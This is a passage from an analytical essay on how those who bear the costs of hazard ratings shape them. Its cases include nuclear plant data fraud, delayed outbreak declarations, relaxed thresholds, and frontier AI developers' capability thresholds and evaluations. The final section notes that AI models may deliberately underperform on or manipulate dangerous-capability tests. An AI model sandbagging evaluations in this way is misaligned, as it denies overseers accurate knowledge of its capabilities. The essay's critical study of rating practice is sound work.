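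Chubu therefore had both opportunity and motive at Hamaoka, and the motive had more to do with time than with the price of stronger buildings. A closed reactor sells no electricity, and each new question from the NRA kept it closed for longer. The lawyers worked for Chubu, but their findings were damaging to the company and agreed with what the NRA had learned separately. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, had already said in the summer that he suspected malicious intent. The main thing missing from the evidence is the honest estimate, so nobody can say how much danger the selection hid.

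### What it cost the company

The NRA suspended its review in December 2025. In January, it discussed refusing the restart and revoking the plant's permit, according to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026). Chubu announced in September that it would withdraw both applications. NRA officials told Jiji Press that no operator had previously withdrawn an application because of its own fraud (*Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*). If Chubu applies again, the review will start from scratch, after more than ten years of work on the first attempt. An owner that expected to be caught would be unlikely to risk this to avoid a higher hazard estimate.

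The people responsible lost less. Katsuno, by then chairman, and his successor as president, Kingo Hayashi, resigned at the end of September. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that Chubu announced action against seven former executives in November. The company asked Katsuno to voluntarily return the equivalent of three months' pay, and said a former head of the civil engineering department would return a year's salary. It did not punish Hayashi, because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

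## Delay in declaring disease outbreaks

At Davis-Besse and Hamaoka, a regulator decided what a worse hazard estimate would mean for the owner, but when a government reports a disease outbreak, the cost depends mostly on how other governments react. About a quarter of the world's states restricted travel or trade during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and about a quarter did so during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Private companies add to the damage. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* concludes that government decisions only partly explain why travel to West Africa broke down during the Ebola epidemic.

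Governments have been trying to solve this problem since 1851, when they held the first international conference on cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) describes the bargain that followed, in which countries report disease early and other countries limit measures that harm trade. Neither side has reliably kept it. From 1951, WHO rules required countries to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours, but the WHO had no power to enforce them. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (2000), countries often did not report outbreaks because they feared losing travel and trade, and they pointed to the losses other countries had suffered after reporting.

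### Why a government might wait

Governments are tempted to delay reporting an outbreak because many outbreaks die out before the rest of the world notices. Suppose that reporting immediately would lead to travel and trade bans that cost the country $200 million, but would also bring in experts who could stop the disease. If the government waits and the outbreak dies out, the country loses nothing. If the outbreak spreads, the country still faces the bans, and the disease causes another $300 million of damage at home.

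Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a government $200 million, while waiting costs it $500 million if the outbreak spreads and nothing if it doesn't. Reporting is then cheaper for the government on average only if the chance of spread is above 40%. At 20%, waiting saves it $100 million on average. If an epidemic would also cost other countries $5 billion, waiting at that 20% chance costs them $1 billion on average.

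*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, a study of meningitis reports from African countries, notes that reporting can also bring medical help, including vaccines. If early help were worth $120 million to the country in the example, and waiting meant losing it, reporting would cost a net $80 million. The government's threshold for reporting would fall to 16%, so it would report the outbreak at 20%.

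### The Ebola declaration in 2014

Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, had to decide whether to declare the West African Ebola epidemic a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone would bear most of the cost of a declaration. The Associated Press (AP) later obtained internal emails and memos that show how senior staff discussed the decision. CBS News published the AP's investigation as "Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show", and CTV News published the AP's follow-up report on the WHO's reply.

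| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The WHO announces an Ebola outbreak in Guinea |
| Mid-April | A WHO Ebola expert in Africa tells Geneva that the known cases are "the tip of an iceberg" and asks for experienced staff |
| 4 June | Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, tells headquarters that senior staff in Africa have proposed declaring an emergency |
| 5 June | Sylvie Briand, who runs the WHO's epidemic diseases department, argues against it |
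| 10 June | Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others send Chan a memo advising caution |
| 9 July | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activates its emergency operations center |
| Late July | A traveler with Ebola flies from Liberia to Nigeria |
| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC, after nearly 1,000 deaths |

Briand wrote that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. Briand later told the Associated Press that a declaration was "sort of a death warrant" for a developing country. The memo of 10 June acknowledged that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but it warned that declaring an emergency, or even convening the expert committee, "could be seen as a hostile act". Staff also worried about the countries' economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca that October, which many Guineans hoped to join.

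Guinea's government gave the WHO only confirmed Ebola cases and left out suspected and probable ones. Pierre Formenty, a WHO Ebola expert, wrote in a trip report that the government did this to reassure foreign workers in the mining industry, which brings in most of Guinea's foreign currency. A government spokesman said that officials had never tried to hide the scale of the outbreak. If Formenty was right, the government left out cases to make the outbreak look smaller, though the numbers it did report may have been accurate.

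### The WHO's explanation

The WHO denied that politics played any role and said that people had misread the documents. In its talking points, it argued that people crossed the borders between the three countries so freely that spread among them did not justify a declaration. The WHO wanted to see whether countries without such traffic were at risk, and a spokeswoman said this became clear only when the sick traveler reached Nigeria. Christopher Stokes, the general director of Doctors Without Borders, found it strange not to call an epidemic in three countries international.

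The denial is hard to accept because the memo's warning about a "hostile act" plainly concerns diplomacy. The WHO also depended on the cooperation of the governments that would bear the cost, much as a dam inspector depends on the dam's owner. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who sat on its Ebola emergency committee, said the organization tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities.

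Briand's argument was more than a favor to those governments, because a declaration could have done more harm than good if it had brought travel bans and little help. However, the International Health Regulations list a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions among the reasons for a state to report an event, whereas WHO staff treated that risk as a reason to hold off on a declaration.

Honest misjudgment explains part of the delay. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had usually ended after a few hundred cases at most, and reported cases in Guinea and Liberia had fallen in the spring. An American expert who returned from Guinea in May thought the outbreak would soon end. The WHO was also dealing with polio and a new coronavirus, MERS, after years of budget cuts.

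The WHO's internal scale for allocating its own staff and money helps to separate these explanations. In the spring, officials rated the outbreak grade 2, which meant moderate public health consequences and did not risk alarming Guinea's trading partners. They did not raise it to grade 3, the highest, until late July. If the cost to West Africa had been the only obstacle, they would probably have used grade 3 in June. Either they did not yet see how serious the epidemic was, or they were also reluctant to commit the resources that grade 3 required.

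### What the reviews concluded

In March 2015, Chan commissioned an independent panel to examine the response, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The panel concluded that the delay in declaring an emergency was unjustifiable, and that officials seemed to have hoped good diplomacy would be enough. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) describes the later examinations as unanimously critical. Some concluded that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. That judgment covers the whole response, so it doesn't show how many people would have lived if Chan had made the declaration in June.

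Events after 8 August supported both sides of the June argument. The United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to West Africa, Britain and France promised clinics, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. But Bruce Aylward, the WHO's top Ebola official, said that many people had responded to the declaration by trying to restrict travel. The delay had not protected the three countries from such measures, since mining companies were evacuating foreign workers and neighboring countries were restricting travel that summer.

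### Whether expected barriers slow reports

The Ebola documents are unusual because they record the reasons for waiting. For most outbreaks, researchers can see only when a government reported, and a late report may mean that the government did not know about the outbreak sooner. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2024) notes that research has concentrated on whether countries can detect and report outbreaks.

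States may report disease outbreaks late because they are unable to report them sooner or because they are unwilling to. Catherine Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) compares these explanations using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that delays result from unwillingness as well as inability. She concludes that better surveillance systems may not be enough unless the economic and political costs of reporting also fall.

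Her result fits the incentive, but no dataset records unwillingness directly, so researchers have to infer it from which countries report late. Those countries may differ in other ways that the data do not capture. The data also omit any outbreak that a government successfully hid, which probably makes concealment look rarer than it is. The current Regulations took effect only in June 2007, so countries had a narrower duty to report for more than half of the study period.

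Some delay is unintentional. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* explains that laboratories vary widely in how quickly they can identify a disease, particularly one new to the area. The WHO also generally needs laboratory confirmation and the consent of national authorities before it verifies an outbreak. Waiting for confirmation can delay even an honest government, and a reluctant government can stall by withholding consent.

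Outside scrutiny seems to speed up declarations. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* found shorter delays in countries with more internet access and a freer press. Both make an outbreak harder to hide, but they also help health officials hear about it, so either effect could explain the finding.

According to the same study, China reported 300 cases of SARS to the WHO on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days earlier. Some of that time was needed to recognize a new disease. But in April 2003 China dismissed its health minister after it emerged that Beijing had far more cases than officials had admitted. Fear of trade barriers may not have been the main reason for the secrecy, since the government also worried about unrest and its own standing.

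### The travel bans after Omicron

In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with an alarming number of mutations. South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November and held a press conference the next day. On 26 November, the WHO named the variant Omicron and cautioned against hasty travel restrictions. By then, Britain had stopped flights from six countries in the region. On 29 November, the United States began barring most travelers from eight countries.

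Only two of those eight countries, South Africa and Botswana, had confirmed any cases when the Americans announced the ban. The other six were included because their neighbors had found the variant. Dutch officials also found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it, but the British and American bans still covered only African countries. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the world was punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

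The governments that imposed the bans also had a reason to do so, because they didn't know how dangerous Omicron was and even a short delay might have given them time to vaccinate more people. Britain removed all the countries from its list in mid-December and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the month. By then the variant was spreading widely in both.

The risk of bans discourages governments from paying for sequencing, because a country that looks hard for new variants is more likely to find one first. A government can avoid a costly rating by searching less, and still truthfully report that it has found nothing.

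But South Africa did report Omicron, even though it had faced similar bans after announcing another variant in December 2020. It would have struggled to keep Omicron secret because, as with asteroid 2024 YR4, others could see the evidence: laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong were also putting sequences of the variant into a shared international database. The bans show that honest reporting can harm a country, but they aren't evidence that the harm made anyone report less honestly.

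### The inquiry into Sicily's figures

The same problem can arise within a country. During the pandemic, Italy assigned each region a color, with red zones under the strictest rules. According to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, the regions sent their figures to the national health institute, and the health minister used the institute's monitoring to set the colors. Regional governments therefore supplied the data used to decide whether their own shops and restaurants could open.

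On 30 March 2021, police put three people under house arrest in an inquiry into Sicily's health department. Investigators alleged that officials had changed the numbers of new cases and tests to keep Sicily out of the red zone, according to Tp24's *Sicilian health chief probed over 'altered' COVID data* (2021). They also investigated Ruggero Razza, the region's health chief, who denied the accusations but resigned, saying he wanted to spare the regional government controversy.

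Much of the evidence came from intercepted phone calls. SiracusaOggi's *Inchiesta sui dati covid in Sicilia, nelle intercettazioni spunta anche Siracusa* describes a November 2020 conversation in which Maria Letizia Di Liberti, who ran the unit that handled the data, and Salvatore Cusimano, an official there, discussed tests to recover and other figures to "spread". Blitz Quotidiano's *Sicilia umiliata dai dati fasulli del covid*, an opinion column, says that Razza allegedly asked staff to spread out deaths to keep the daily figure below 20.

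Changes of this kind can be hard to spot. If 30 people die on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, officials can report 19 for each day, which keeps the total correct and both days below 20. They can also invent negative tests, which lowers the share of positive results without hiding any cases. If 1,500 of 10,000 tests are positive, adding 5,000 invented negatives reduces the share from 15% to 10%.

Part of the accusation against the officials looked weak. According to BlogSicilia's *La dirigente indagata torna al suo posto e anche col massimo dell'indennità* (2022), prosecutors in Palermo believed that the number of deaths had no effect on a region's color. Spreading out deaths might have made the daily news less alarming, but it could not have kept Sicily out of the red zone. Di Liberti told prosecutors that her department had suggested classing Sicily as at risk before the figures required it, because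 the trend was worrying. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid restrictions.

Razza returned to his post in June 2021. By April 2022, the courts had lifted Di Liberti's house arrest and her suspension from public office, and the region had put her in charge of another department, but she was still under investigation. An open investigation does not establish that anyone falsified figures, so the case is better evidence of an incentive to under-rate the hazard than of actual under-rating.

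According to another Blitz Quotidiano column, when Italy's national government considered automatic restrictions above 250 infections per 100,000 people, the regions replied that they would test less and so find fewer infections. This is one columnist's account, but it describes a real weakness of automatic rules. Because the restrictions depend only on the number, anyone who wants to avoid them has to change the number rather than argue about what it means.

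### A level above the emergency

Adding an alert level below a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) might reduce the pressure to delay by making the first public alert less drastic. The panel that reviewed the Ebola response proposed such a level. In January 2020, the committee advising the WHO on the new coronavirus split over whether to recommend declaring a PHEIC, and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared a PHEIC a week later.

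Countries considered a lower alert when they negotiated changes to the International Health Regulations, but the amendments they adopted in June 2024 added a higher one instead. A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It is spreading widely to and within several states.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
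- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, so the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full. The United States has rejected the amendments.

An extra alert level reduces the pressure not to report only if other countries respond to it differently. In the earlier example, the government faced $200 million in losses from bans and would report only if the chance of spread was above 40%. If a mild alert brought the same expert help but only $50 million in losses, that threshold would fall to 10%. If other countries responded to the mild alert with full bans, the threshold would stay at 40%.

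The new level could have this effect indirectly, by making a PHEIC look less extreme. Governments might save their harshest restrictions for a pandemic emergency, so a PHEIC would do less harm to a country like Guinea. But they might also take the PHEIC less seriously and send less help. Many governments did little after COVID-19 was declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020 and acted only in March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal force under the Regulations at the time.

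The higher level may also impose costs on new parties. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their current production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Once the agreement is in force, those companies and the rich countries where most of them are based could have a reason to want the declaration delayed, while poorer countries could want it sooner because they would receive many of the supplies.

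## Changes to the threshold itself

Countries added a level to the WHO's scale in 2024, but whoever controls a scale can also change what an existing level means or requires, so that the same evidence brings a lower rating or lighter duties. This is called threshold redefinition. Suppose inspectors honestly find that 40 dams have more than a 1% chance of failing, and that six of those have more than a 5% chance. If the government raises the threshold for "unsafe" from 1% to 5%, the owners of 34 dams no longer have to make repairs, even though the inspectors' findings are the same.

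The checks that catch misreporting don't help when the threshold itself changes. Whoever bears the obligations also has to persuade the people who write the scale only once, and the new threshold then applies to every later case. But these changes usually happen in public, so opponents can object. Governments, regulators and AI companies have all changed thresholds, sometimes for good reasons.

### Beijing's red alert for smog

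Beijing had 45 days of heavy pollution in 2014 (a daily average above 200 on China's air quality index) but never issued a red alert, its highest level. The public and experts questioned this, according to a China Daily report quoted in Kekenet's *这句话怎么说(时事篇) 第862期* (2015). In March 2015, the city lowered the threshold. Under the new rule, given in the Beijing Municipal Education Commission's emergency plan, a red alert meant that forecasters expected more than three days of heavy pollution.

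Beijing issued its first red alert on 7 December 2015. Xinhua reported that the city took half of all cars off the roads, advised schools to close, stopped outdoor construction and made listed factories cut or halt production. Two months later, the city announced it would raise the threshold, according to China Daily's *Beijing to raise threshold for issuing air pollution 'red alerts'* (2016). The final plan, which took effect in December 2016, required four days above 200, including two above 300, or a single day at 500.

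The first red alert shows what difference this made. An orange alert had begun on 7 December, and forecasters expected heavy pollution to last until the 10th. A forecast on the evening of the 8th, which Huanqiu published, put that day's pollution at heavy, the 9th at severe and the 10th at moderate. If 7 December also averaged above 200, the city's successive plans would have rated the episode as follows:

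| Plan | Conditions for a red alert | Rating for 7–10 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Heavy pollution for more than three days | Red |
| 2016 | Four days above 200, including two above 300; or one day at 500 | Orange |
| 2023 | Three days above 200, including one above 300 | Red |

Under an orange alert in the 2016 plan, schools would have stayed open and most cars could have kept driving. The Beijinger's *Changes to Beijing's Emergency Air Pollution Response System Due Dec 15* (2016) points out that under the same plan, four days at an AQI of 299 would bring only a yellow alert, which restricts no cars. The 2015 plan would have made those four days a red alert.

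Zhejiang Online (2016) reported officials' reasons for the change. The environment ministry wanted Beijing and its neighbors to use the same levels, and the city wanted to count very high readings on a single day and disrupt daily life less. The new plan let districts decide whether to close schools and let factories keep running any process that didn't pollute. But it also banned nearly 400,000 of the oldest gasoline cars during both orange and red alerts. These cars made up about 8% of the city's light gasoline vehicles but produced more than 30% of that group's nitrogen oxides, so an orange alert could cut more pollution than before.

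The objection was about health. IFLScience noted that fine particles had peaked at 291 micrograms per cubic meter during the previous red alert, while the WHO recommended a daily average of no more than 25. Caixin's *Beijing Sets New Rules to Automatically Trigger 'Red' Smog Warnings* (2016) instead described the change as an attempt to answer criticism that the city had responded too weakly. Both views have some basis, because the plan made red alerts harder to trigger for long spells of smog and easier to trigger for one extreme day.

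### When a large bank counts as well managed

The US Federal Reserve rates large banking groups on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each of the three gets one of four grades: broadly meets expectations, conditionally meets expectations, deficient-1 or deficient-2. A single deficient-1 used to be enough to deny a group "well managed" status, but the new rule requires two deficient-1 grades or one deficient-2. The Fed's Board adopted the change on 5 November 2025 by six votes to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

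A group that isn't well managed may need the Fed's approval for acquisitions and investments that its competitors can make freely. Under the old rule, it could also expect enforcement action, because the Fed presumed that any deficient grade warranted it. The Fed dropped that presumption for deficient-1 grades.

The Board did not change the criteria for the grades themselves, so it could apply the old and new rules to the same evidence, and it did so in its final notice in the Federal Register (2025) for the 36 groups it rated in the third quarter of 2025. Of these, 17 were not well managed under the old rule, compared with 10 under the new rule, or 14 after including the separate ratings of the groups' subsidiary banks and foreign banks' American operations.

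The Board argued that, in its experience since 2018, a group with one deficient-1 rating was generally strong enough to withstand stress. It added that no single component determines the overall result in its other rating systems. It also found that groups rated not well managed had capital ratios about three percentage points higher than the others. That is weak evidence of good management, because a bank can have plenty of capital and poor controls. The rating may also have contributed to the gap, because slower growth tends to raise a capital ratio, and the Board found that average annual asset growth fell from 3.5% to 1.1% after groups lost well-managed status.

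Governor Michael Barr cast the vote against the change. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), he wrote that it "effectively redefines the term 'well managed'". A group could now have material weaknesses in capital planning and serious deficiencies in cybersecurity and internal audit, and still qualify as well managed. He also considered the change unlawful. The law requires a satisfactory management rating where one exists, and he regarded the governance and controls component as that rating. The Board replied that all three components assess management, so none of them is the management rating.

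Supervisors graded Silicon Valley Bank's governance deficient-1 in 2022, which meant that the bank was not considered well managed, as Fortune (2023) reported. It collapsed in March 2023. Several commenters on the proposal said that the bank would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The Board answered that the failure involved much broader problems. Under the old rule, the bank received a justified warning that it apparently would not have received under the new one, but it failed despite the warning.

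### Oregon's wildfire map

Oregon went further and abolished its hazard rating. A statewide map released in early 2025 had identified areas at high wildfire risk. Urness (2025), in *Oregon House passes bill to repeal controversial wildfire risk map*, reported that roughly 100,000 properties faced stricter rules. Their owners had to follow tougher building codes and clear vegetation to create "defensible space" around buildings. Many also blamed the map for higher insurance costs.

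Oregon's senate voted unanimously in April 2025 to repeal the statewide wildfire hazard map, and the house followed in June with one vote against. The bill removed the map and its use in building codes, land-clearing rules and sellers' disclosures to buyers, according to Nesteroff (2025), in *Oregon Repeals Statewide Wildfire Hazard Map and Mitigation Requirements*. Local governments can still adopt stricter building codes.

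According to Oregon Senate Democrats' *Broad-based Collaboration Will Replace Flawed Wildfire Maps to Protect Oregon Communities* (2025), the bill's sponsors said that the map did not correctly represent differences between individual properties and that repeal would heal a deep division among Oregonians. Rural owners had complained for months that the state had rated their land without anyone looking at it. Dacia Grayber, the legislature's only professional firefighter, cast the only vote against the repeal. She acknowledged that it was politically the right choice for many of her colleagues, according to *Oregon abandons wildfire risk maps* (Aton, 2025).

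Repeal did not make any house less likely to burn. The state could have inspected disputed properties if the map was inaccurate, and reduced or subsidized the duties if they were too expensive. But keeping the map only for information might not have satisfied the owners, because they believed that insurers were also responding to the rating.

### Severity and the 2009 flu pandemic

In 2009, the WHO rated the danger of an influenza pandemic on a separate scale of six phases. Phase 5 meant sustained community outbreaks in more than one country of a single WHO region. Phase 6, a full pandemic, meant sustained outbreaks in a second region as well. Neither definition included the severity of illness.

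When the WHO's member states met in Geneva on 18 May, its swine flu alert had been at phase 5 since 29 April. The weekend before, Japan's cases had jumped from 4 to 129, a sign that the virus might be spreading in a second region. Britain, China, Japan, Mexico and others asked Margaret Chan, the Director-General, to be cautious. The British health minister, Alan Johnson, warned that phase 6 could trigger costly and risky actions, such as switching factories from seasonal to pandemic vaccine, for a virus that seemed mild. He wanted severity to count as well as spread. Chan promised to follow the governments' instructions carefully, "particularly concerning criteria for a move to phase 6", according to CIDRAP News' *WHO is urged to go slow on declaring pandemic* (2009).

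On 26 May, the WHO announced that it would ask experts whether to change the definitions. In CIDRAP News' *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases* (2009), Keiji Fukuda, who later joined in the memo advising caution over Ebola, explained the reluctance to raise the alert level again. He said earlier increases had focused attention and brought in resources, but many countries were already responding well, and another increase could create extra work, panic and cynicism for little benefit. When a reporter asked whether the WHO would seem to be bowing to political pressure, Fukuda cited the US government's 1976 vaccination campaign against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

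In the end, the threshold did not change. On 11 June, the WHO declared phase 6 because of sustained spread in more than one region, and separately described the pandemic as moderate, as WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009) records. By then, 74 countries had reported over 27,000 cases and 141 deaths. If phase 6 had also depended on severity, the same outbreak might have stayed at phase 5.

The governments may still have gained more than three weeks. Whether Japan's outbreak met the criterion in May depended on the definition of sustained community spread, which the WHO was also reviewing. Waiting for clearer data was defensible, but Chan had publicly told the countries facing the costs that she would take instructions from them.

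### Telling recalibration from evasion

Outsiders rarely learn exactly why somebody moved a threshold, so they have to judge from the circumstances. Five questions are useful:

| Question | Beijing | Federal Reserve | Oregon | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a costly crossing just happened, or was one close? | Yes, the first red alerts | Yes, 17 of 36 groups were over the line | Yes, about 100,000 properties faced new rules | Yes, the virus was spreading in Japan |
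| Was there new evidence? | Mainly about disruption | Experience since 2018, which critics disputed | Complaints about accuracy | Yes, most cases were mild |
| Did changes run in one direction? | No | Yes, alongside other looser bank rules | Yes, outright repeal | The threshold did not change |
| Did anyone re-score past cases? | The Beijinger did, roughly | Yes, the Fed did | No sign of it | No sign of it |
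| Who asked for the change? | The city and the environment ministry | The Fed itself | Rural owners and their legislators | Governments facing the costs |

The answer to the first question is yes in all four cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them. People seldom review a threshold until it burdens someone, so honest and evasive changes both tend to come then.

New evidence is more informative, as long as it concerns costs to society as a whole. In the dam model, society's line should rise if the obligation turns out to cost everybody more than expected, or if the danger turns out to be less harmful. It should not rise just because the cost bearer dislikes paying its share. The mildness of swine flu was evidence about harm, so the governments had a good argument whatever their motives. Beijing had learned what closing a city's schools costs society, but this was not evidence that the smog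 was less harmful than the city had thought. In Oregon, complaints about the map's accuracy were more a reason to correct individual ratings than to stop rating.

If threshold changes are honest corrections, some of them should make the scale stricter. Beijing lowered its red-alert threshold in 2015, raised it in 2016 and lowered it again in 2023. The Beijing Municipal Ecology and Environment Bureau described the last change as a step towards eliminating heavy pollution. A city that only wanted fewer red alerts would be unlikely to lower the threshold, though Beijing may have been responding to different complaints at different times. The Fed made its change while regulators were also proposing to ease capital rules and stress tests for large banks. Barr saw a worrying trend, but officials who sincerely thought the rules were too strict would have made the same changes.

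The Fed re-scored past cases and counted the groups that would gain the better label, but that count doesn't show whether they deserve it. The more useful test would be to follow groups with a single deficient-1 and see how many later got into serious trouble. With only 36 groups and few failures, even that might be inconclusive.

A request to change the threshold from the people who bear the costs is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but they may be right, since they often know the most about those costs. Oregon's homeowners, unlike the dam owner in the model, would lose their own houses in a fire, so their opposition is some evidence that the duties weren't worth their cost. It isn't conclusive, because insurance covers part of an owner's loss and a burning house endangers the neighbors.

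The 2009 request has the best justification of the four, and Oregon's repeal has the weakest as a correction to a hazard rating. The tests do not settle whether the other two are justified. Beijing's plan raised the threshold in exchange for tougher rules on old cars, and the case for the Fed's plan depends on whether one serious deficiency predicts trouble, which neither side has shown.

### The case for moving a threshold

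Leaving a badly placed threshold unchanged also does harm. If the published threshold in the dam example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the owner of a dam with a 0.1% chance of failure would spend $100 million on repairs to prevent an expected loss of $10 million. Many such cases could also reduce the public's trust in the rating, as Fukuda feared. Similarly, if nearly half of all large banks are "not well managed", the label does little to identify the worst ones.

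Raters also have an incentive to evade a threshold quietly when crossing it triggers overly burdensome obligations, which is worse than moving the threshold openly. Beijing had three spells in 2015 with at least three days of pollution readings above 200 before it issued its first red alert, according to The Beijinger's *Beijing Issues First Ever Red Alert Over Air* (2015). The article mentions doubts about whether the city was willing to declare an alert that would disrupt transport, schools and business. Some of those spells may have been too short to qualify for a red alert, and forecasts can be wrong, but at least one lasted five days.

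Beijing issued a red alert on 15 December 2016, the day its higher threshold took effect, for smog that it expected to last up to five days. *Beijing issues first smog red alert for 2016* (Ma, 2016) contrasts this quick response with the city's slowness the year before. One episode can't show that the new threshold made officials more willing to act, since the forecast was severe and they had recently faced criticism for waiting. But a higher threshold that officials act on may protect people better than a lower one they avoid applying.

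## How AI developers rate dangerous capabilities and what a higher level costs

An AI company writes the scale it uses to rate its models' dangerous capabilities, so it can move a capability threshold without a regulator's permission. It also tests its own models, assigns the level and pays for the safeguards that a higher level requires. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies for their most powerful models by December 2025. Nine of those policies set capability thresholds.

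### Writing the threshold

The definitions below concern biological and chemical weapons. The first comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The others come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as quoted by METR.

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
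| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process without human intervention |
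| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

Words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" can be read narrowly. Suppose a model gives novices excellent help with making a known pathogen but poor help with releasing it. OpenAI's definition of High covers only creating the threat, so the model would meet it. Anthropic's definition also mentions deployment, so the company's staff could argue that the model falls short.

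Some of OpenAI's wording makes low ratings less likely. It compares each new model with the tools available in 2021, so small improvements add up from one model to the next. If it compared each model with the best tools already available, every model might add only a little and none would count as meaningful help.

Even when a definition includes a number, the rating can depend on the baseline. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate AI research, and one way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress. The April version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compared progress with the rate the company would expect without AI's help. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose that best rate was a ninefold gain a year, that progress without AI would now have slowed to threefold, and that AI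 has brought it back to ninefold. Two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so AI has doubled the rate and the model meets the April threshold. The July version would require an 81-fold gain in a year, equal to two years of progress at the earlier best rate.

Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which is less likely if other factors keep slowing progress. That is a reasonable argument, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach. A May revision made the threshold for novel weapons harder to reach in one way and easier in another. The model must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist rather than "significantly help" a capable team, but the possible harm only has to be comparable to COVID-19 instead of far worse.

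### Choosing the tests

Developers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions, simulated tasks and trials comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. None of these tests exactly what the threshold describes. If a model does well on exam questions and badly in a trial with novices, the developer has to decide which result matters more, and it can choose the reassuring one without misreporting either.

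Fixing the tests in advance would limit this freedom. Anthropic's policy originally did so, but in October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a requirement for a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are real problems, but a company that picks its tests late may already know roughly how the model will do on them.

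### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. They can let it reason step by step, give it software tools, train it further on the task, or let it try many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model completes a task in 20% of single attempts, and the company's threshold for concern is 50%. With ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds 89% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but only the 20% figure is below the threshold. The 89% figure is more relevant to safety if an attacker could also make ten attempts and recognize the one that worked.

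Weak elicitation is one of the easiest ways to get a low rating, because it only requires doing less work to draw out what the model can do. The report can still describe every test accurately. An outsider would have to repeat the tests with more effort to find out what the model could have done, and few outsiders have the access or the computing power.

Ratings can also come out too low when nobody wants a low result. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy (2026) includes a 2024 review in which the company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It also said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, so it extended the interval to six months. More time should improve each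 test, but it also lets a model go longer without a new one.

The first version of Anthropic's policy set elicitation at 1% of compute and required a safety margin equivalent to scaling the model up sixfold. The company dropped both figures in 2024 because specific methods go out of date. Testers then had to match the effort they would expect from an attacker, which is a better standard in principle but harder for anyone else to check. In the July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but gives no figure.

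The model may also deliberately underperform on tests. According to Anthropic's policy, AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Even a diligent and honest rater could then assign too low a level.

### Who has to prove what

Test results are often ambiguous, so a model's rating can depend on what the staff have to prove. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The model stays at the lower level if they have to show that it has crossed, but moves up if they have to show that it hasn't. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same choice at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where its inspector general found that it had in effect demanded proof of danger.

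Anthropic's 2024 policy put the burden of proof on the lower rating, which required a case that the model was far from the threshold. Under the current policy, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if the company determines that it does, so a model can be rated below the threshold while doubts remain. Anthropic must still explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

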